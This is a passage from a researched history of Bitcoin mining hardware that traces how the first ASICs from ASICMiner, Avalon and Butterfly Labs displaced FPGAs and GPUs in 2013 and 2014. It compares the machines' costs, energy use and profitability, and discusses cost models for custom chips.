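Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013) describes a much smaller sale, of 7.5% of future profits at a company valuation of 40,000 bitcoins, which would have raised 3,000 bitcoins. Taylor's account implies a price of 0.1 bitcoins per share, because a later price of 4 bitcoins was a fortyfold return. At 0.1 bitcoins per share, the sale would have raised about 16,400 bitcoins. The larger figure is more plausible, since 3,000 bitcoins were then worth only around $30,000, far too little to pay for a chip.

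ASICMiner had the final specification by 22 September and sent the design to the factory soon afterwards. The chip used a 130 nm process, the oldest and cheapest of the three. GLBSE then shut down without warning, and ASICMiner lost contact with many of its shareholders until it obtained the exchange's records in December.

The company showed photographs of its chip on 28 December, about three months after tape-out. On 3 January 2013 it reported that the samples had passed every functional test and that their power use was within the expected range, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *ASIC Mining Updates* (2013). As many as 30% of the chips may have been faulty, compared with a normal rate of about 5%. Guo said this could be a sign of deeper trouble, but a 30% failure rate only requires making 43% more chips than are needed, and the problem did not stop the project.

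By the end of January ASICMiner had boards with 64 chips each. It had switched on the first of them by 14 February, running at 1.7 TH/s according to Bitcoin Magazine and 2 TH/s according to Taylor. The hash rate of the whole network was then about 25 TH/s. ASICMiner said its full first batch would exceed 12 TH/s and that it had already ordered another 50 TH/s.

ASICMiner later had trouble expanding its data centre and started selling hardware after all. It first sold boards, then a single-chip USB stick that ran at 330 MH/s and used 2.5 watts. ASICMiner's shares reached 4 bitcoins each in October 2013.

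### Avalon

Guo and N.G. Zhang, the designer of the Icarus FPGA board, had talked about building an ASIC since March 2012. Guo told Bitcoin Magazine that serious work began after Butterfly Labs' announcement because the Avalon team did not want one company to have a monopoly, the same reason ASICMiner's founders gave.

The team designed the chip's logic itself but had a chip-design company turn it into a layout for a 110 nm process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, because the layout software was too expensive to buy. Guo thought the working relationship with this company was Avalon's biggest advantage. Butterfly Labs and another competitor, bASIC, were passing on dates from their contractors, while Guo followed each stage closely enough to announce a one-week delay a month in advance.

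Avalon paid for the chip by selling machines before it had built them. It offered 300 at $1,299 each, about $390,000 in total. The company first planned to ship in late February 2013, but moved to an earlier date and began shipping on 19 January.

The first machine reached Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, on 30 January. Garzik had paid full price, but Guo had returned 25 bitcoins as thanks for work on Bitcoin's software. Guo had also moved Garzik to the front of the queue and asked for a review in exchange. *Avalon ASIC miner review* (Garzik, 2013) reports that the machine made 65 to 67 GH/s, above the 60 Avalon had promised. It earned almost 15 bitcoins in 20 hours, but Garzik's mining pool had been lucky that day, and the normal rate was about 11 a day. The machine restarted itself every four to six hours at first, apparently from overheating, and it overloaded the backup power supply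 in Garzik's office. According to Bitcoin Magazine, it paid for itself in nine days, helped by a rise in the price of bitcoin.

Sources disagree about how much power the machine used. Avalon first announced 600 watts, then suggested that the real figure would be 120 to 160. *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race* (mrb, 2013) gave 440 watts on the day of the first delivery, while Taylor gives 600. Using a power meter, Garzik measured 620 watts at 66.3 GH/s, or 9.4 watts per GH/s.

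ZeptoBars' *Avalon* (2013), a later study of a chip taken from a working machine, supports the higher figure. It gives about 2.5 watts and 282 MH/s per chip. Garzik's status readout lists 24 groups, apparently of 10 chips each. If so, the machine had 240 chips, which would run at 68 GH/s and draw 600 watts. Taylor's count of 300 chips is probably too high, since it would imply 85 GH/s.

Together, the 300 machines would add at least 18 TH/s, about 80% of the network's hash rate at the time they shipped. Guo had expected Butterfly Labs and bASIC to deliver first, and had planned to make one batch of machines and then sell chips to other builders. Instead, Avalon temporarily had a monopoly, which its founders had set out to prevent.

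Avalon later sold chips in batches of 10,000 and took orders for more than a hundred batches, but it had trouble delivering them. In September 2013, after shipping around 1,000 machines, it offered refunds on all chip orders, according to l33tdawg (2013) in *Pioneering Bitcoin hardware company to offer full refunds for all chip orders*. Zhang's company, Canaan (2025), still sells mining machines under the Avalon name.

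### The projects that delivered nothing

LargeCoin had announced a mining chip before any of these teams did. It said on 6 March 2012 that it would build a structured ASIC and deliver it in July, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *LargeCoin*, but gave no significant news of the project after 12 March.

bASIC came from BTCFPGA, which had sold a successful FPGA miner called the ModMiner. It announced the project on 3 September 2012, taking orders at $1,069 for a machine that would make 27 GH/s. The promise soon rose to 54 GH/s and then to 72, though nobody outside the company had seen a working chip. mrb reports that the design used a 90 nm process and that the company claimed to have one or a few prototypes in a laboratory. As the delays grew, customers cancelled, and the project's leader admitted to being out of their depth.

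Bitcoin Wiki's *bASIC* dates the project's cancellation to 9 January 2013. It gives the same date for a claim, later withdrawn, that an Asian investor had bought the project. Four days later, the project's leader advised customers who wanted refunds to have their card companies reverse the charge instead.

The third was the Reclaimer, from the operator of DeepBit, once the largest mining pool. Bitcoin Magazine's *Butterfly Labs Offers Lifetime Warranty, ASIC Competition Surges On* (2012) describes a top model offering 80 GH/s for $2,800 from March 2013. By the end of January, mrb thought the operator had abandoned the Reclaimer.

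Three of the six announced projects produced a chip, and one of those three was so late that it led to a court case. Unannounced attempts are probably missing from this count. Buyers in 2012 had little to help them tell the projects apart. Bitcoin Magazine compared four of the companies and took the similarity of their promised figures as a sign that the products were real, but two of the four never delivered.

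### What a first chip cost

All three successful teams developed their chips for far less than chip companies usually spend. *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think* (mrb, 2013) collected the makers' published figures, which the table lists with each team's funding and schedule. The costs cover design, masks and a small first batch of packaged chips, except for Taylor's $500,000 figure for Butterfly Labs, which covers only masks.

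| | ASICMiner | Avalon | Butterfly Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 130 nm | 110 nm | 65 nm |
| Development cost | about $150,000 | $200,000 to $300,000 | about $500,000 |
| Main funding | Share sale, about $160,000 | Advance sales, about $390,000 | Venture capital and advance sales |
| Serious work began | July 2012 | June 2012 | Before June 2012 |
| First machine in use | February 2013 | January 2013 | April 2013 |

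mrb also gives $500,000 for a 65 nm chip, but this was the estimate of ASICMiner's parent company for a chip it had decided not to make. It happens to match Taylor's figure for the masks. A complete 65 nm project would therefore have cost somewhat more than the table suggests, particularly in the United States. mrb told one reader that $150,000 would buy a 130 nm chip in China but not in America or Europe.

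Brian Piercy, a reader with experience of chip projects, objected that the figures left out most of the work. He said he had never seen a team anywhere finish an ASIC design for less than $500,000, because engineers' pay before tape-out depends on how many features they have to test. Bitcoin Wiki's *ASIC* quotes an earlier paper by Taylor that gives a cost of $100 million or more for chip projects on the previous manufacturing generation.

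mrb agreed that most ASICs cost much more, and replied that a mining chip is an extreme case. It consists of one small circuit repeated many times, so the engineers have little to design. It also tests itself. If the chip finds valid hashes at the expected rate, it works. An ordinary chip has many functions that engineers must check separately, and a mistake in any of them may mean paying for new masks.

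The reply is convincing about design and testing. ZeptoBars' photographs show the Avalon chip as a single block of logic with no memory, and within days of showing its samples, ASICMiner could confirm that they worked. But the low figures probably depend on cheap labour too. mrb budgets as little as a few thousand dollars for designing a simple chip, which would not pay an engineer's salary for long, but the founders could work for a share of the profits.

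Self-testing shows whether a chip computes correctly, but not how much power it will use. Butterfly Labs' chip computed correctly but used more power than promised, and the company had already designed its machines around the promised figure. It therefore had the worst delay, despite having the newest manufacturing process and the most money. ASICMiner and Avalon used older processes, promised less, and came close to meeting their targets.

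ASICMiner went from founding to mining in about seven and a half months, and Avalon took about the same time from the start of serious work. The Bitcoin Wiki quotes Joseph Bonneau, then a researcher at Princeton, as saying that analysts thought this might be the fastest turnaround from problem to working chip in the history of integrated circuits.

### What the ASIC makers took from FPGAs

The teams wanted a working chip quickly, so they started from designs that miners had already tested on FPGAs. Taylor describes all three chips as loosely based on FPGA miners. They did not need to be the best possible chips, because even a mediocre ASIC would outperform everything then on sale.

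ASICMiner's chip used the same kind of pipeline as an FPGA miner and completed one hash per clock cycle. Avalon's chip also had one pipeline, while Butterfly Labs put 16 on each chip. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* says the Butterfly Labs ASIC followed the company's own FPGA design.

The first ASICs used the same kind of pipeline as FPGAs and were not much faster per chip. A Spartan-6 FPGA ran at 215 MH/s, the Avalon chip at 282 and the ASICMiner chip at about 330. But each ASIC was small and cheap, and used about a quarter of the power. The Avalon chip was 4 millimetres square. At the first batch's price, a complete Avalon machine cost about $5.40 per chip, including the case, power supply and controller. A board with one Spartan-6 cost about $400.

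Putting hundreds of chips in one machine made power delivery and cooling more important, and FPGA builders had experience with both. When Garzik opened the first Avalon, one of the boards carried Zhang's forum name, ngzhang. The machine ran cgminer, an existing open-source mining program, so Avalon only had to write a driver for its hardware.

FPGA makers also helped their customers move to ASICs. Butterfly Labs offered to buy back its old machines, and BTCFPGA let people waiting for a ModMiner switch their order to a bASIC and gave a rebate to those who already owned a ModMiner. These offers kept the news of better hardware from hurting FPGA sales. They also moved customers from existing products to ones that had not yet been built, which turned out badly for bASIC's customers.

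Avalon, Butterfly Labs and BTCFPGA all had experience with FPGAs, but only Avalon delivered its ASICs close to the original date. Board design and hashing circuits carried over from FPGAs, while managing a chip factory's schedule and predicting a chip's power use were new problems.

### FPGAs and the first ASICs compared

The next table compares three FPGA machines with the first ASIC machines. The Jalapeno figures use the 5 GH/s and 30 watts that reviewers measured, not what Butterfly Labs originally promised. The later Jalapeno price comes from the June 2013 version of a page that Fast wrote for the company.

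| Machine | Type | Price ($) | GH/s | Watts | $ per GH/s | Watts per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Spartan-6 board | FPGA | 1,060 | 0.86 | 39 | 1,230 | 45 |
| Butterfly Labs Single | FPGA | 599 | 0.83 | 80 | 720 | 96 |
| Butterfly Labs Mini Rig | FPGA | 15,295 | 25.2 | 1,250 | 610 | 50 |
| Avalon, first batch | ASIC | 1,299 | 66 | 620 | 20 | 9.4 |
| Avalon, March 2013 batch | ASIC | 5,500 | 66 | 620 | 83 | 9.4 |
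| Jalapeno, June 2012 price | ASIC | 149 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Jalapeno, June 2013 price | ASIC | 274 | 5 | 30 | 55 | 6 |

At list prices, the first Avalon improved on FPGA miners much more in purchase price than in energy use. The Butterfly Labs Single cost $720 per GH/s and the Avalon $20, a factor of 36. The quad board used 45 watts per GH/s and the Avalon about 9, a factor of 5. Those FPGA figures come from two different machines, but the ratios are similar for the Mini Rig alone, which cost about 30 times as much per GH/s as the Avalon and used about 5 times as much energy.

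The energy gap is small partly because the Avalon chip used a 110 nm process, several generations older than the Spartan-6's 45 nm. Kuon and Rose measured a 14-fold power advantage for ASICs on equal processes. Avalon gave up much of that advantage in exchange for cheaper masks, but its machine still used only a fifth of the power.

The purchase prices are harder to interpret. The first Avalon batch sold for close to cost. After paying $200,000 to $300,000 for development, the team had between $300 and $630 left per machine for everything else, and Guo said they lost money on that round because they underestimated the shipping bill. The price was also low because buyers took the risk of paying months ahead for a machine from a team that had never made a chip, at a time when other teams were failing.

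Once the machines worked, Avalon could charge much more. It sold its next two batches on 2 February and 25 March 2013, both for 75 bitcoins per machine. The dollar price rose from about $1,600 to $5,500 in those seven weeks because bitcoin had risen. AnandTech's *The Rush to Bitcoin ASICs* values the March machines at more than $7,500 each and reports that all 600 sold out in 15 minutes. Avalon's manufacturing cost cannot have risen nearly that fast, so buyers were paying for the bitcoins they expected to mine.

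Butterfly Labs also priced its machines far below what impatient miners would have paid for one in stock. In April 2013, CoinDesk calculated that the company's 5, 25 and 50 GH/s machines would all earn back their price in seven to eight days at the then-current exchange rate, if they arrived immediately. No buyer could count on that, because the wait was two months or more and difficulty was rising.

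These profits raised the question of why anyone would sell such a machine. *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considered several answers, including the makers' need for money to start production, and found none fully convincing. The need for money explains the first batch, since Avalon could not have made its chip without advance sales, but it does not explain the later ones. By then, Avalon could sell a machine for 75 bitcoins, about what the machine would mine in a week at February's difficulty. Selling brought in that amount immediately and left the buyer with the risk that difficulty would rise.

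The $20 figure is therefore a better estimate of what the first ASICs cost to make than the later prices, which show what miners had to pay. At $5,500, an Avalon still cost about a seventh as much per GH/s as the Mini Rig. At $7,500, it cost about a fifth as much, roughly the same as the ratio in energy use.

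## 2013 to 2014: how fast the older hardware stopped paying

People who already owned graphics cards or FPGA boards in early 2013 had already paid for the hardware, so it made sense to keep a machine running as long as a day's bitcoins were worth more than a day's electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, graphics cards stopped covering their electricity costs around July 2013, and the more efficient FPGA boards around the end of January 2014.

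### What 1 GH/s earned in a day

A machine running at 1 GH/s makes 86,400 × 10⁹ tries a day, and on average it needs difficulty × 2³² tries to find a block. Its daily revenue is therefore:

revenue per GH/s = 86,400 × 10⁹ × block reward × coin price ÷ (difficulty × 2³²)

The reward was 25 bitcoins throughout 2013 and 2014, so the formula reduces to about 503,000 × coin price ÷ difficulty. This leaves out transaction fees, which *Bitcoin Mining and its Energy Footprint* (O'Dwyer and Malone, 2014) also omitted from a similar calculation because they were a small part of the total.

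| Date | Difficulty (millions) | Coin price ($) | Revenue per GH/s per day ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2013 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 13 | 2.00 to 2.20 |
| 1 February 2013 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.40 |
| Early April 2013 | 6.6 | 105 | 7.90 |
| Early June 2013 | 12 | 129 | 5.50 |
| Late August 2013 | 70 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Mid-September 2013 | 128 | 130 | 0.51 |
| 1 January 2014 | about 1,100 | 754 | 0.35 |
| Mid-March 2014 | 4,250 | 479 to 567 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

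The prices are for the nearest first of the month, from Webster's *Bitcoin Price in 2013* and Official Data's *Bitcoin Price in 2014*. The last difficulty is quoted from O'Dwyer and Malone, and the others are calculated from what people reported at the time.

Three reports from 2013 give the income of a single machine. At the end of January, Garzik's Avalon normally mined about 11 bitcoins a day. On 5 April, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell mentioned that people with the new machines were earning 5 bitcoins a day (Maxwell, 2013, *A mining pool at 46%*). In early June, a 5 GH/s Jalapeno earned about 1.5 bitcoins a week (CoinDesk, 2013).

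The August and September figures come from estimates of the network's total hash rate. AnandTech gave 500 TH/s on 27 August, and CoinDesk's *Bitcoin mining difficulty soars as hashing power nudges 1 Petahash* (2013) gave 914 TH/s for 16 September. The two January figures rely on Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin's 'Difficult' Past*. It reports a single drop of about 9% in late January 2013 and a calculated fall of 99.71% over the year in an unchanged machine's income in bitcoins.

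AnandTech calculated that a 2 TH/s machine would earn $54,000 a month at then-current rates, or $0.90 per GH/s per day, close to the table's August figure of $0.94.

### When electricity cost more than the coins

At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1 watt for a day costs about half a cent. A Radeon HD 7970 therefore cost $1.42 to $2.01 a day in electricity for each GH/s, depending on which estimate of its power draw is right. The Butterfly Labs Single cost $0.46, the quad Spartan-6 board $0.22, and the first Avalon between 4 and 5 cents.

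The next table gives the approximate date when each of the older machines stopped earning enough to pay for its electricity. It repeats the calculation at 6 cents, the data-centre price used earlier, and at 2.1 cents, the price for which mrb drove a farm of graphics cards more than 2,000 miles to East Wenatchee, Washington, in 2011.

| Price per kWh | HD 7970 at 285 W | HD 7970 at 200 W | Butterfly Labs Single | Quad Spartan-6 board |
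|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | Early July 2013 | End of July 2013 | End of September 2013* | End of January 2014 |
| 6 cents | Mid-September 2013* | Early October 2013* | Mid-February 2014 | Mid-March 2014 |
| 2.1 cents | Early February 2014 | Mid-February 2014 | Early April 2014 | Summer 2014 |

The starred machines were worth running again for a few weeks around 1 December 2013, when a bitcoin cost $948. All these dates could be off by a few weeks because they rely on estimates of the difficulty between known points.

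Graphics cards were already close to unprofitable before anyone had received an ASIC. Atlas Pool's *Bitcoin block records* puts the average difficulty in 2012 at 2.11 million. At that difficulty, with a reward of 50 bitcoins per block and a price of $7 per bitcoin, 1 GH/s would have earned $3.30 a day. The reward halved on 28 November 2012. On 1 January 2013, a 285-watt card was roughly breaking even with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rise in bitcoin's price that spring kept it running until summer.

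The price rise late in the year also kept FPGAs covering their electricity costs for longer. If the price had stayed at its October level of about $128 and the difficulty had risen just as fast, the quad board would have stopped covering its electricity costs around the end of October. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because miners would have added fewer new machines at a lower price, and the difficulty would have risen more slowly.

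An FPGA board used a sixth to a ninth as much electricity as a graphics card for the same work, but it stayed worth running only about six months longer. Cheap power helped as much, keeping a graphics card in East Wenatchee worth running slightly longer than a quad FPGA board in a home that paid 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The first ASICs did not last much longer than the FPGAs. If the network's hash rate doubled every three months after mid-March 2014, the first Avalons would have stopped covering the cost of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in April 2014, less than three months after the quad board did. The Ethereum Foundation (2014), which supports another blockchain, used that growth rate in an example in June 2014.

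These results fit Taylor's chart, which compares daily revenue per GH/s with each machine's electricity cost, also at 20 cents. In Taylor's account, revenue levelled off while miners used GPUs. New ASICs then pushed it below the cost of running GPUs, then FPGAs, and eventually all but the newest ASICs. Taylor labels the chart's FPGA line as the Spartan-6 but describes it in the text as Butterfly Labs' machine. The difference matters because the Butterfly Labs Single first stopped paying about four months before the Spartan-6 board.

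O'Dwyer and Malone reached a different result for FPGAs. They found that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, both GPUs and FPGAs were close to profitable until mid-2013. Their date for GPUs is reasonable, but their FPGA result is weak evidence about the FPGAs people bought for mining, because it was based on a Digilent Nexys 2, a development board that made 5 MH/s on 5 watts. That is 1,000 watts per GH/s, twice as much as the graphics card they compared it with and 22 times as much as the quad board.

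The same paper estimated that Bitcoin mining used between 0.1 and 10 gigawatts in early 2014 and concluded that this was comparable to Ireland's power use of about 3 gigawatts. The revenue figures make the 3-gigawatt figure unlikely. The difficulty in mid-March corresponds to a hash rate of 30,400 TH/s. To use 3 gigawatts at that rate, the average machine would have needed about 100 watts per GH/s, slightly more than the Butterfly Labs Single. Such a machine would have lost money at any electricity price above 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the network consisted of ASICs using between 1 and 9.4 watts per GH/s, it drew between 30 and 290 megawatts.

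A machine could cover its electricity bill and still not be worth buying or keeping. Taylor notes that miners also unplugged hardware to make room for newer machines. AnandTech wrote in August 2013 that a high-end graphics card would take more than 12 months to pay for itself after electricity. By AnandTech's figures, the card used 384 watts per GH/s. Even at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost $0.92 a day per GH/s, leaving almost nothing to pay for the card.

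### Three measures of how long the switch took

The time ASICs took to replace other hardware can be measured in at least three ways, which give answers from five months to twenty. Histories of mining often describe the change as quick without specifying what was timed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, for example, dates the first mining ASICs to 2012 and says they quickly displaced GPUs and FPGAs. In 2012 people could order an ASIC, but nobody had received one.

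| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Public FPGA mining code, May 2011 | First ASIC machine ships, January 2013 | 20 months |
| First ASIC orders, June 2012 | Butterfly Labs stops selling FPGA machines, about November 2012 | 5 months |
| First ASIC machine ships, January 2013 | Graphics cards stop covering electricity at 20 cents, July 2013 | 6 months |
| First ASIC machine ships, January 2013 | Quad FPGA boards stop covering electricity at 20 cents, January 2014 | 12 months |

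FPGAs were the most specialised hardware miners could buy for twenty months, from fpgaminer's release of the open-source code until Avalon shipped its first machine. Making a chip took only seven or eight of those months. For about a year before that, neither Avalon nor ASICMiner had started in earnest. If someone had funded a chip in May 2011, ASICs could have arrived much sooner.

Butterfly Labs stopped selling FPGAs five months after the first ASIC orders, which shows how quickly an announcement can end a market. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (Cocco and Marchesi, 2016) lists the FPGA Single as on sale until 17 December, which would make the gap six months. Its dates come from archived copies of the company's website, so the page may have stayed up after sales ended.

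Customers were comparing FPGAs with ASICs that had been promised but not yet delivered. Cocco and Marchesi's data also include promised figures. The average they give for new machines falls from 73 watts per GH/s to 1 watt in December 2012, then rises to 6 watts in April 2013, when Butterfly Labs had real machines to measure.

For the owner of a working machine, the relevant period starts when ASICs began running. From then, a graphics card stayed profitable for only six months and a good FPGA board for twelve. For owners with cheap electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the periods were about eight and fourteen months.

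### How fast the network grew

Income per machine fell because the total hash rate rose. In mid-February 2013 the network ran at about 25 TH/s. Maxwell wrote on 5 April that it had gained 10 TH/s within a couple of weeks of ASICMiner coming online and the first Avalons shipping, and that the gain had now reached 15 TH/s. The two makers' first batches, at roughly 12 and 18 TH/s, were large enough to account for the whole increase.

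Maxwell was writing in a discussion about a mining pool that had reached 46% of the network. ASICMiner was mining mostly through a large pool called BTC Guild. Avalon's machines responded to new work too slowly to do well on P2Pool, a pool without a central operator that worked on a ten-second cycle. Maxwell added that people earning 5 bitcoins a day had little reason to fuss over it.

By 6 June 2013 the hash rate was about 149 TH/s. CoinDesk's *Exponential leap in Bitcoin hash rates* (2013) reported that it had risen from 128 TH/s in a day and called this one of the biggest changes in Bitcoin's history. Much of the jump may have been luck. Websites estimate the hash rate from the number of blocks that miners find, and with around 150 blocks a day, chance alone would produce a rise of this size every couple of weeks. The longer trend is clearer. The network reached 420 to 440 TH/s in mid-August,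 about twice that in mid-September, and 30,400 TH/s by mid-March 2014, which was about 1,200 times its level thirteen months earlier.

Song and Aste (2020), in *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased*, estimate that the hash rate doubled every 261 days between mid-2011 and early 2013, and every 38 days from then until early 2015. Growth did speed up, but 38 days is too short an average for the later period. It would mean that the hash rate grew about 600,000-fold in two years, whereas Bitcoin Magazine's yearly figures imply growth of about 11,000-fold, with a doubling every 43 days in 2013 and every 73 days in 2014.

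Each manufacturer's share of the total is harder to establish. In a press release, Butterfly Labs (2014) said it had finished shipping nearly 45,000 orders in mid-December 2013 and claimed almost half of the network's hash rate. The network then ran at about 7,700 TH/s by the estimate used above, so the average order would have had to supply about 86 GH/s. The claim looks high because most of the company's models were slower than that, but it is possible because some customers bought several machines or a large Mini Rig.

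### Why the delivery date mattered so much

When difficulty rises at a steady rate, a machine can mine only a limited number of bitcoins, however long it runs. The share that it mines in its first three months depends only on how much the difficulty grows in that time:

share mined in the first three months = 1 − 1 ÷ (growth in difficulty over three months)

Taylor uses the average growth in Bitcoin's difficulty up to 2017, 13.7% every two weeks. At that rate, difficulty rises 2.3-fold in three months, which gives the 57% mentioned earlier. Over its whole life, the machine mines only about 8.4 times as much as in its first two weeks.

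The network's computing power grew much faster in 2013, so an unchanged machine's income in bitcoins fell about 340-fold over the year, or 4.3-fold every three months. At that pace, a machine mines 77% of its lifetime total in its first three months and 95% in its first six. A customer whose machine arrived six months late would lose nearly everything it could have mined.

A 5 GH/s Jalapeno would have mined about 0.8 bitcoins a day in early February 2013. When Butterfly Labs cleared its backlog in mid-December, the same machine would have mined about 0.003 a day. The rise in bitcoin's price offset part of this drop in dollars, but the customer could have gained from that rise by buying bitcoins instead.

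Taylor therefore recommends counting a machine's cost in bitcoins. For example, in August 2013 the Texas company CoinTerra began taking orders for a $14,000 machine that would run at 2 TH/s, with delivery in December. AnandTech calculated that at the rates of the time the machine would earn back its price in just over a week. At the 1 September price, $14,000 would have bought 107 bitcoins. If the machine had started on 1 January 2014 at its full promised speed, it would have mined roughly 65 bitcoins by the end of the year, before paying for electricity. The buyer would probably have made a profit in dollars, but would have made more by buying bitcoins instead.

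CoinTerra planned to add 2,000 TH/s in December, four times the whole network's capacity in August. It received 150 orders in the first 24 hours, enough for 300 TH/s. Anyone who calculated a payback time from August's difficulty ignored how much other buyers' machines, including CoinTerra's, would raise that difficulty.

Large buyers understood this and, according to Taylor, negotiated to receive the first machines from each batch. Small buyers had to wait, and they also faced more uncertainty because a single machine might never find a block. The Ethereum Foundation considered an ASIC with one chance in 100,000 of winning each block, on a network that doubled every three months. Its owner would have a 15.9% chance of ever winning a block. Joining a pool removes that risk but doesn't stop average income from falling.

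### ASICs against ASICs

After the first ASICs, new ones had to beat other ASICs, not just graphics cards and FPGAs. Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017, many with venture capital and experienced chip engineers.

Designers had plenty of room to improve because the first chips used old manufacturing processes. Tuur Demeester, a newsletter editor who also did publicity for CoinTerra, told CoinDesk (2013) that difficulty was rising so fast because mining was catching up with current technology. The first ASICs used processes of 100 nm or more, while 28 nm was now within reach. He expected the growth to slow once miners had caught up, as it did in 2014.

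The strongest early design was Bitfury's chip, which appeared in mid-2013 and used a 55 nm process, not the newest. According to ZeptoBars' *Bitfury* (2013), the chip's designer had worked on a few FPGA projects but had never made an ASIC. The schedule was so tight that the team skipped the usual cheap test run, in which several customers share one set of masks, and paid for a full set. A mistake would have been very expensive, but the chip worked the first time.

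Bitfury's chip made about 2.5 GH/s, nearly nine times as much as Avalon's, and used 0.8 watts per GH/s. Its designer laid it out by hand instead of assembling it from standard blocks. The chip also had many "rolled" circuits running in parallel instead of the long pipeline of the first ASICs. Each circuit reused the same hardware for successive rounds, as the FPGA designs for small chips had done.

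Another saving came from the power supply. Mining chips run at a low voltage, so most machines needed converters to step the supply down, and these made up 20 to 40% of a mining server's cost. Bitfury's chips could be wired in series to divide a higher voltage between them, which removed the need for converters.

A large data-centre company paid Bitfury's development costs and received the first 40,000 chips. At 2.5 GH/s each, those chips would have supplied 100 TH/s, about a fifth of the network's hash rate in late August 2013.

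The Swedish company KnCMiner had a 28 nm chip by October 2013, and HashFast of San Francisco and CoinTerra followed soon after. Taylor found their machines much cheaper than Bitfury's for the same hash rate, but less energy-efficient. They used more than 1.1 watts per GH/s, although CoinTerra had promised 0.6. Its chief executive had called heat the main difficulty, since each chip would produce 250 watts from 300 square millimetres. The finished designs put four pieces of silicon in one package that drew several hundred watts and needed water cooling.

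HashFast and CoinTerra both went out of business. Taylor attributes this partly to the many efficient Bitfury chips that miners had installed in the preceding months and to rival 28 nm machines shipping at the same time. The difference in energy use probably mattered less than the timing. In mid-March 2014, a machine using 1.1 watts per GH/s earned 6 or 7 cents a day for each GH/s. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity cost about half a cent, less than a tenth of that revenue. The larger problem for its owner was that revenue had fallen by four fifths since the start of the year.

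Butterfly Labs, Spondoolies and the Chinese company Bitmain also designed 28 nm chips, aiming for about 0.7 watts per GH/s. The table lists the machines on sale over these two years. Most of the later figures come from Cocco and Marchesi, KnCMiner's energy figure from Song and Aste, and the Antminer S5 details from mrb.

| Machine | Date | $ per GH/s | Watts per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, first batch | January 2013 | 20 | 9.4 |
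| KnCMiner Jupiter | October 2013 | not given | 1.5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S1 | December 2013 | 4.10 | 2.0 |
| Bitmain Antminer S2 | Early 2014 | 1.70 | 1.1 |
| Bitmain Antminer S4 | Second half of 2014 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Bitmain Antminer S5 | December 2014 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Between the first Avalon and the S5, energy per hash fell 18-fold and the purchase price per GH/s fell 55-fold. The move from FPGAs to the first Avalon had cut energy per hash only 5-fold. Most of the energy gap between FPGAs and ASICs therefore developed after the first ASICs arrived, as chip makers moved to newer manufacturing processes and better designs. By the end of 2014, the quad FPGA board used almost 90 times as much electricity per hash as a new ASIC machine, close to the ratio in Magaki and colleagues' simulated design.

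### Mining machines in 2025 and 2026

Efficiency has since improved much more slowly. Machines in use in June 2024 averaged 28.2 joules per trillion hashes, 24% better than a year earlier, according to the University of Cambridge. That is only slightly better than the best new machine of March 2020, which Song and Aste list at 30. If the average kept improving at the same rate, it would have reached about 16 by mid-2026. Difficulty has also stopped climbing steeply. It was 128 trillion in late July 2025, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Difficulty History*, and 141 trillion in mid-October 2026, according to Newhedge's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Estimator*. Margins are thin. Farahani's *Hashrate Index Roundup (July 13, 2026)* reports weekly rewards of about $184 million for a network running at 930 million TH/s, or 2.8 cents per TH/s per day. A machine with the average efficiency of June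 2024 would use about 3 cents of electricity to earn those 2.8 cents, at the median price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that miners reported to the University of Cambridge.

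## Why the switch was so fast: cost models and other explanations

A custom chip replaces programmable ones only if its savings cover the one-time cost of designing it. Taylor's research group based two cost models on this condition, with Bitcoin mining as a main example. By both models' estimates, a mining ASIC would pay for itself at a very small scale. But bitcoin's price, its block reward and the way customers paid for machines also changed during these years, so low design costs may not fully explain the fast switch.

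### The two-for-two rule

Magaki and colleagues proposed a "two-for-two rule" for deciding when to build a custom chip. The computation's existing annual cost must be at least twice the chip's one-time engineering cost, and the chip must at least halve the total cost of ownership per operation. A chip that meets both conditions at least breaks even in a year.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of YouTube spending $30 million a year on converting videos, when a custom chip would cost $10 million to design. If the chip only halved the running cost, YouTube would spend $10 million on the design and $15 million on converting videos in the first year, $5 million less than before.

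The rule is one point on a break-even curve. If r is the existing yearly cost divided by the NRE, the chip has to make each operation cheaper by a factor of

s = r ÷ (r − 1)

If the yearly cost is twice the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, the chip has to cut the running cost in half. If the yearly cost is only 1.1 times the NRE, the chip has to cut the running cost to one-eleventh. At ten times the NRE, a 10% saving is enough.

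Khazraee and colleagues note that most custom chips in the research literature far exceed the twofold requirement, so the main obstacle is the NRE. Mining is an extreme case, since a 28 nm mining server in Magaki and colleagues' simulation cost about a thousandth as much to own per GH/s as graphics cards. With savings that large, a chip breaks even almost as soon as the yearly cost of GPU mining exceeds the NRE.

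### What a mining chip costs at each process node

*Moonwalk* is about which manufacturing process a chip designer should choose. For each of eight processes, Khazraee and colleagues estimated the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost of a mining chip and designed the server with the lowest total cost of ownership. They then calculated the level of GPU spending at which each process became the cheapest choice.

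| Process node | NRE ($) | Masks alone ($) | $ per GH/s | Watts per GH/s | Cheapest once GPU costs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 561,000 | 65,000 | 74 | 26 | $610,000 |
| 180 nm | 602,000 | 105,000 | 28 | 11 | $867,000 |
| 130 nm | 790,000 | 290,000 | 15 | 4.4 | $10.6 million |
| 90 nm | 1,054,000 | 560,000 | 6.5 | 2.2 | $34 million* |
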